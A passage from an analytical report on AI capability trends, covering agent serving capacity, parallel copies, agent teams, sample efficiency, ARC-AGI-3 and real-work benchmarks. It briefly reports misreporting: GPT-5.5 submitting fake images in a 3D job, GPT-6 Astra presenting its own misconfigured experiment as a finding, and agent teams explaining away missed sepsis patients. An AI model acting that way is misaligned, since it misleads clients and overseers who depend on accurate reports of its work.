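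Hardware also differs in ways that FLOP/s don't capture. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. The GB300 serves 41 times as many agents, though its peak arithmetic speed is only about eight times as high.

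In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) applied the formula to all the advanced chips that could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable models nonstop, those chips would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since a full-time job takes about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, that is roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips would run about 1.9 billion agents. These are estimates based on hours, and Li and Bye note that the quality of agents' work varies.

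### How fast capacity is growing

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure is based on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. If agent capacity kept growing at this rate, the number of agents would double every five and a half months, and a million would become 21 million in two years. A single year of growth is weak evidence for such a trend, especially since that year included a new generation of chips.

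Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Whoever has the best model also can't use all of this capacity. Epoch AI judges that most AI computation probably doesn't go to the leading developers, and those developers need a good part of their share for training. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. As long as it grows faster than total capacity, training takes a growing share of the chips, though this can't continue indefinitely.

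### When more copies get more done

A million copies of a model can attempt a million separate problems at once. The mathematics OpenAI released in October suited this approach, because solving one problem rarely depended on solving another. In many other jobs, each step needs the result of the one before.

Suppose a proof has 20 steps that must be done in sequence, and each attempt at a step takes an hour and succeeds one time in ten. A single agent needs ten attempts per step on average, or 200 hours in all. Fifty copies trying each step in parallel will almost always succeed within the first hour, so they finish in about 20 hours. A million copies would also need 20 hours. Only greater serial speed or a shorter proof would reduce the time further.

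The gain from repeated attempts has a simple formula. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand make one almost certain. Repeated attempts can therefore turn an unreliable model into a reliable system without improving the model.

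The formula gives the chance that at least one of the hundred answers is correct, but someone still has to find a correct one. This is easy when a computer can check each answer, as it can with a proof written in Lean. If nobody can check the answers, a person who picks one at random is right 1% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

Imperfect checking is also a problem. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and a reviewer accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, the reviewer accepts about eleven, and about ten of those are wrong. As in the breast-cancer screening problem, false positives outnumber true ones because true cases are rare.

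Voting can replace checking if the model is right more often than not. If each of 101 independent voters answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more voters makes it even less accurate.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. The formula suggests one reason. Suppose a field has ten problems that the model has about a one in ten chance of solving per attempt, ten more at one in a hundred, and so on. Then each tenfold increase in copies solves about ten more problems, so going from a thousand copies to a million adds only about as many solved problems as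 going from one to a thousand.

Naam also points to OpenAI's own researchers, whose average token use rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each one ran rose only 1.6-fold. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. His distinction between speed and intelligence also matters less here, because this report defines superintelligence by performance. A swarm that solves a problem no individual could solve has performed better, whether or not we call it more intelligent.

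### Teams of agents in 2026

Copies that work on one job together have to divide it up and combine the results, and in mathematics this has worked. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result also came from many agents working together.

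These results show that teams of agents can do work at the frontier of mathematics. Determining whether teamwork helped would require knowing how far a single agent would have got with the same computation. OpenAI says single agents produced almost everything in its October release. Paliskara and colleagues also cite an experiment with 260 agent configurations in which coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks.

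In their own experiments, each of several users had a separate agent, and the agents had to share something scarce. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared budget that could not cover all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent handling everyone's requests achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% when each researcher had an Opus 5 agent and the agents could message one another. Larger teams tended to stall. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

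Letting agents message each other didn't always help either. In a simulated clinic where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time with messages and 81% without them, when they could still read shared patient notes. These agents served people with competing wishes, so the experiments tested bargaining as much as teamwork. A company that ran a million copies towards one goal would avoid some of that conflict.

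Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found problems even among agents with a common goal. They asked for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445.

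The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. With two weaker models, the gap was one and five points, though on other tasks it didn't grow with ability in this way. The teams' programs saved money by treating fewer people, so the result reflects the teams' priorities more than their skill.

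Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents stuck to their own part of the program and were less likely than a lone agent to test whether the whole program was safe. When they noticed patients being missed, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to change any part of the program to meet them.

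A leader also helped in the shared-budget experiment. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single coordinator, but the largest teams, serving sixteen, did not. The failures are therefore partly organisational, and designers can fix such failures, as human institutions have partly fixed theirs. But nobody has shown that fixes for teams of nine agents will work for a million.

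### Do copies share the same mistakes?

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, and critics object that attempts by copies of one model are not. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average is 1%, so the formula predicts that a thousand attempts per problem will solve nearly all of them, when they would actually solve only half. For the same reason, a committee of a hundred copies of KataGo would have fallen for the same ring-shaped encirclement as a single copy, because all of them would have wrongly estimated that victory was nearly certain.

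Defenders reply that copies needn't behave identically. A developer can give them different instructions, information and tools, or add models from other companies. Even without these changes, chance variation in their outputs leads them to try different approaches. People who attended the same universities also share blind spots, but they still learn a lot from one another's criticism. This reply is right about errors that come from an unlucky start or a missed fact. It is weaker for errors that come from training, because changing the prompt doesn't change the parameters, and rival companies train on much of the same text.

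A check that doesn't depend on the model answers the objection better. Lean rejects a faulty proof even if a million copies approve it, and a factory test exposes a bad engine design. Such checks catch errors the copies share, but they don't supply the missing idea, so the unsolved half of the problems stays unsolved. A treaty or a long-range business plan may be impossible to check until years later, and in that case agreement among a million copies could be about as much evidence as one copy's judgment.

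## Learning from few examples

Machines usually need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, although a million copies can share it once one machine has learned it. Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Data is the resource that people most often say humans still use better than machines.

### Words heard and tokens read

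*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day until the age of 18, that makes 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. Patel puts the training text of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. For the larger figure, the ratio is:

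40 × 10¹² ÷ (280 × 10⁶) ≈ 140,000

Large language models train on about five orders of magnitude more language than children receive, though the gap depends on the model and the age of the child. Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of public text at 300 trillion tokens. A model trained on all of it would train on about a million times as much text as an 18-year-old has read. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the gap at four or five orders of magnitude, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts it at three or four.

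These ratios compare only the amount of data, but sample efficiency also depends on how much the learner learns from it. One model learns thousands of subjects, compared with a few for a person. If a model held as much specialised knowledge as 1,000 people, dividing its text among them would reduce the ratio from 140,000 to 140. That division is too generous to the model, because most of what 1,000 people learn is the same language and everyday facts, which the model needs to learn only once.

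Patel also doubts that breadth explains the gap, because models need a lot of data even to learn one more skill. He reports that AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules. Late in training, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

### Sight, sound and touch

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates how much information reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of 12. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and recordings from guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second adds only about 20%:

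10⁶ fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸ waking seconds) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

At about four bits a token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model.

But people who are blind from birth miss nearly all of that information and are about as intelligent as everyone else, as Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments on the essay. He added that a fair count would include the images that leading models train on. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much a child learns. Experience of the world may still matter, since a blind child handles objects, moves around and learns the results of actions through other senses.

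Learners may need far fewer examples of a word if they can see what it refers to. In an older experiment that Scientific American describes, researchers trained a simple model on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with transcripts of the speech around the child. The model learned to match many words to the right pictures, with accuracy close to that of two models trained on far more language.

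### What evolution supplied

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of a model's training, and childhood only adds the finishing touches. The size of the genome limits how far this can be true. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record:

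3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Cannell estimated that a network with as many connections as the brain would hold about 10¹⁵ bits. Even if every base pair described the brain, the genome could store less than 1/100,000 of that. The genome also holds far less data than a current AI model such as Kimi K2.6, whose parameters take up about 500 gigabytes. So evolution cannot have stored a vocabulary or detailed knowledge of the world in the genome, and people must learn most of what they know during their lives.

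A small genome can still have a large influence on learning. A short rule can generate a large, regular structure, so genes can lay out the brain in a way that makes some things easy to learn. Genes also supply drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which direct a child's attention to useful experience. In Patel's analogy, evolution determined the settings and goals of the learning process, but each person still has to do the learning.

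Apart from what the body and surroundings contribute, whatever makes people such quick learners must fit into the genome's 750 megabytes. It therefore can't be a vast store of facts that engineers would have to collect to build a machine that learns as well. But a compact design can still be very hard to find.

Much of people's speed at new tasks comes from prior knowledge, whether inherited or learned in childhood. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game by hiding ladders, monsters and keys behind meaningless textures, so that players could no longer recognise them. The time people needed to finish the game rose from less than two minutes to more than 20, and they explored almost at random. Removing most of those cues barely affected a learning program that had started with no prior knowledge, because the program had never used them.

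### Learning from the prompt

A trained model has prior knowledge too. If its prompt describes an invented notation, the model can often use the notation correctly after one example. This learning lasts only while the text stays in the session.

This makes a trained model the fairer comparison for an educated adult on a new task. But a model needs a lot of data to acquire the ability to learn from few examples. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the internal mechanisms for this ability develop only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 9 to 18 times what a person takes in by age 18, and people can learn from a single example long before then.

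Size may also matter, because larger models need less text to reach the same loss. The brain has 10 to 100 times as many synapses as the largest models are thought to have parameters. But Patel calculates from the published scaling law that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text, which removes only one of the five orders of magnitude. The calculation applies to present training methods, and a brain may follow a different law.

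### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, test how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers' collection for the main track includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Since 2025 they have also limited repetition by capping the total number of words a model reads, including repeats, at ten times the size of the collection. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that reading a thousand-word article ten times counts as ten thousand words towards this limit.

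The BLiMP test measures how often a model assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair that differs in one grammatical detail, so guessing scores 50%. In the 2025 contest, some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well on this test as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was trained on trillions of tokens. But the contest models fell short of people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks. Charpentier and colleagues also mention a study in which models of this size did much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

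The 2026 contest, the fourth, has attracted more entries. The smaller track had 127 in September, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). One of the paper's models ranked eighth on the grammar test with 72%, compared with 65% for the organisers' standard model. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing also scores 50%, it ranked sixth with only 53%. The best score in the main track was 60%.

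A model can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but hardly any common sense. This fits the idea that children learn about the world mainly through their senses and then attach words to what they already know. Attempts in the contests to supply the missing experience have not worked well so far. No entry in the 2024 track for text with images beat the organisers' models, though the design of that track may be part of the reason.

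Many entrants have tried presenting text in order of difficulty, as a school does, but the winners have usually changed the model's design or training goal instead. So the order of the text probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Learning games

Games allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can count how much a program has played. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. By then it had played about 20 million games, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A professional playing five games a day would need about 11,000 years to play as many.

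Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so the comparison overstates how much training AlphaZero needed to reach human level. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that AlphaZero matched human champions after 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. He based this on 100,000 training updates of about 4,000 positions each, but he miscalculated the total as 4 million positions instead of 400 million. At his rate of 100 positions a game, the correct total is 4 million games, about 100 times as many as a professional plays in ten years.

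Even if Cannell's figure were right, AlphaZero would have had another advantage, because it learns from the positions it searches as well as those it plays. It examined 80,000 positions a second in its match against Stockfish. Cannell estimates that people imagine at most a tenth as many positions per move as such programs examine, so a person must learn more from each one.

EfficientZero, a program from 2021, reduced its need for real experience by learning to predict the consequences of its actions and using those predictions to plan ahead. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, tested it on 26 Atari games, with the equivalent of two hours' play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 109% and its mean was 194%. An earlier program, DQN, had needed 500 times as much play for similar results.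 *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calculates that some other record-setting programs had trained on the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play.

The averages combine very different results from individual games. A 2024 version, EfficientZero V2, raised the median to 129% but beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. In Asterix, a fast game with frequent rewards, it scored about 62,000, compared with the human's 8,500. In Private Eye, where players must explore for a long time before scoring, it scored 100 and the human about 70,000. We would expect losses like this if people rely on knowing in advance what clues, doors and thieves are.

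### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize built a set of games to test learning in unfamiliar situations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games avoid language, numbers and familiar symbols, but players can use basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent on finding out what the game is about. For each level:

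score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 1% for that level. ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight.

*VISTA* (2026) reports that ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing 486 members of the public, without selecting for any special skill. Ten first-time players tried each game, with a 30-minute cutoff. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level, so it leaves out people who got stuck. ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of the ten finished it, so its statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that most people can.

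In March 2026 no leading model scored even 1%. The scores on ARC Prize's results page then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

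Astra scored 99.9% when the software around it preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes. It was more sample-efficient than a typical person, but it cost far more. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that current AI cannot learn quickly in unfamiliar situations. Astra did bring a huge amount of prior knowledge to the games, as adults do to a new video game. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which ARC Prize believes happened with its two earlier tests. That practice would give the models an advantage over the members of the public who set the baseline. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, so the scores are weak evidence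 of how well AI would learn a job in which both the goal and the feedback are unclear.

### Two conclusions from the gap

Writers have drawn different forecasts from the gap in language data. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human-level AI is not close because current AI lacks something essential that nobody knows how to supply. Byrnes also thinks something is missing, but concludes that much better learning algorithms have yet to be discovered. He guesses that with the right algorithm, a single consumer graphics card could train and run a human-level AI.

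The two views are compatible, as Byrnes pointed out. The brain is a physical system that learns language from a few hundred million words, so a better method than today's exists, at least for brains. We can't tell from the gap whether researchers will find that method next year or in 50 years.

Byrnes argues that current AI is missing something that prior experience would not supply. Even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, he argues, no known general algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, because car companies would already be using one that could.

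*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that prior knowledge, sensory data and brain size explain most of the gap, and that known methods such as learning in imagination could close much of the rest. Developers have also had little reason to use less text while it was cheap. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. In one experiment, a model first trained on 160 million tokens of computer-generated grid patterns then learned language faster than a model first trained on ten times as much web text.

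Many of these methods replace data with computation. EfficientZero needs only two hours of play because it does a great deal of planning. If this is the general pattern, better sample efficiency will require large data centres rather than Byrnes's single graphics card, and faster hardware will help achieve it. The essay's case is stronger for games than for language, since nobody has yet trained a leading language model on as few words as a child encounters.

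### The ideal learner

Human learning may itself be far from the best possible. The usual standard is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s as an ideal form of Bayesian reasoning. The learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next digit. It considers every computer program that could be producing the sequence and gives a program that is L bits long a starting weight of:

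2^(−L)

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so simpler explanations count for more. The learner drops any program that gets a digit wrong, then predicts the next digit that has the most total weight among the remaining programs. After 0101010101, for example, the remaining programs include "repeat 01 forever" and "print 01 five times, then print only 1s". If the second is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the first one's weight, so it has little effect on the prediction.

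This learner needs very little data. Each time it makes a mistake, it drops programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and a true program K bits long always keeps its weight of 2^(−K). The total can therefore halve at most K times, so the learner makes at most K mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program produces the data, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

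No computer can carry out the full procedure. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing another digit. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the learner could wait forever for a program's next prediction. Even a limited version quickly becomes impractical, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to check.

Nobody can measure how far people fall short of a standard that can't be computed, but there are signs that the gap is substantial. People forget much of what they see and can compare only a few explanations at a time. Astra's results are more direct evidence because a typical person used about twice as many actions as the model needed, though the best human players may have come closer to the minimum.

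Because the work doubles with each bit, extra computing power alone won't get a machine much closer to the ideal. People find good explanations without trying them all, and machines need ways to do the same. The ideal learner shows that much better sample efficiency is possible in principle, but not that anyone can build a learner that achieves it with reasonable resources.

### When the gap matters

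Poor sample efficiency does little harm when data is plentiful and many people need the same skill. If collecting the examples for one skill costs $100 million and customers use the skill a billion times, the data costs ten cents per use. Patel points out that it would make no sense to train a person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one, but a company trains a model once and can then run it in billions of sessions. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that even if machines always needed 100 times as much data as people, they could still replace many workers.

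The gap is also harmless when a machine can generate its own data and check it. AlphaZero could play millions of games because each one took very little computation and the rules determined who had won. Mathematics has the same advantage when a program such as Lean can check the proofs.

If a skill has only 1,000 uses, however, the same $100 million comes to $100,000 per use. Some data can't be bought because it doesn't exist. A doctor may have to treat a disease with 50 known cases, and a diplomat can't negotiate the same treaty a million times. Many ordinary jobs also depend on facts about one firm that a new employee learns over several months. A machine can do such work only if its earlier training carries over or if it can learn from what fits in its prompt. Automating common tasks profitably isn't enough for superintelligence, because learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples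 is itself a cognitive task.

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Small experiments require little enough computing to provide plenty of data for this. But a full-sized training run takes weeks and produces a single result, so automated researchers would have to learn from very few such runs.

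## Tasks that humans still do better or at lower cost

AI research is one of the jobs that people still do better than machines. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

People may do a task better than machines, do it at lower cost, or give a machine useful advice, but any of these advantages can disappear quickly. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, people got better results than machines in March 2026, but by September their only remaining advantage was lower cost.

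### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand some of his own tasks over to AI, and it failed at all of them. He had come to distrust the usual tests of job skills. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* cites GDPval, an OpenAI test built from realistic tasks across the US economy. Models overtook people on GDPval soon after its release, yet people still do most of the jobs it covers. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

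Epoch AI then expanded Ho's experiment to cover work its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each result by hand against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

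Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A model that meets 82% of requirements on average may still rarely complete a whole task. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to meet each requirement about 97% of the time. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements and missing the harder ones.

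Most of the mistakes were errors of judgement. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but put so much into one chart that it was hard to read.

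Models also rated their own output above better human work. This reduces one of the main benefits of running many copies, because a system that makes a hundred attempts still has to identify the best one.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the finding that no model passed. First, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the testers drop each task once AI can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Second, the standard was high. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so a firm that would otherwise have hired the contractor might be satisfied with the model.

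### Cheap attempts and expensive failures

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 real projects from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the method and the July results. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 16.1% in July 2026. Developers have released stronger models since.

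Freelancers clearly got better results, and the figures suggest that they were often cheaper too. The projects were worth just over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each one. Suppose a client always tries the AI first, spends the full $150, and pays a freelancer $600 whenever the AI fails. The average cost is:

$150 + 0.839 × $600 ≈ $653

Trying the AI first would cost more than the $600 for hiring the freelancer directly. The AI would save money if each attempt cost less than about $97, or if it succeeded more than 25% of the time. The calculation assumes the projects the AI can do are worth as much as the others, and it leaves out the time the client spends checking the work.

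Checking AI work can be hard. According to 新智元, AI graders calibrated on older models overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. AI criticism still helped during the work. Fable 5's system included a second agent that inspected each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for repair. The Center for AI Safety believes this loop is why a larger budget produced better work.

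Many of these projects require ordinary desktop software, which models are quickly learning to use. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI (2026), is betting that AI will gain economically useful skills faster than people can extend their advantages over it. The sixfold rise from 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index supports that bet, though it still left more than four-fifths of the projects to people.

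### Does human advice still help?

A machine can outperform people and still benefit from their advice, in which case it is not yet efficient relative to humans. But in 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 earlier experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A likely reason is that people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI, while people who know less overrule it when it is right.

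Doctors had the same difficulty with GPT-4 in a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. Access to the model apparently helped so little because the doctors often didn't follow it.

These experiments mostly used fixed questions with known answers. People seem to add more when part of the job is working out what a good answer would be. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to make an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) estimates that the final website would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the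 second was a childish bell-ringing game. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

Mollick wonders whether this was a weakness of the AI, a difference in taste or a failure to specify the request. Any of these could explain the bells, since a human designer would also have had to learn what Mollick likes. The poems are harder to excuse, because the model had already read Auden's published criticism, which a careful scholar would have used.

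Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a similar omission in a test of tax work. A client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates qualify, but left out that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. A good adviser would have mentioned this in case the sale fell through. Surge AI sells training and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. One case also doesn't show how often they occur.

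In programming, the newest evidence comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study of how much a better model helps its user. People had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains an existing model, and METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Because everyone had AI, the comparison can't show how much the people contributed.

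The AI proofs of 2026 don't show how much a mathematician's guidance helps. Mathematicians guided some of the proofs, while almost all of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt each, but the two groups solved different problems. To measure the value of guidance, researchers would have to give the same model the same problems with and without a mathematician.

### Moravec's paradox

Physical work follows a different pattern from the desk work described so far. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with marking out every cat in a photograph, which is easy for people but which machines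 couldn't do as well until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had the most time to refine the oldest skills. Erdil thinks age is only part of the answer, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. He thinks that for evolution to refine a skill well, the skill must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Communicating well gave an animal little advantage while the rest of its species did it badly. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but abstract research is too recent to meet either.

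If Erdil is right, people should be closest to the best possible performance in perception and movement. This fits the experiments in which people combined sight and touch almost perfectly. Erdil notes that the prediction assumes evolution didn't find the best design early on. If it had, more time would have brought no improvement.

Erdil also explains why the pattern seems paradoxical. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but natural selection has left little such variation in basic abilities like walking. Walking therefore looks easy, even though it may be harder to reproduce in a machine than mathematics. As a rough forecasting rule, Erdil suggests that AI is likely to automate a task sooner when there is a wider gap between the typical and the best performer among people with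 equal training.

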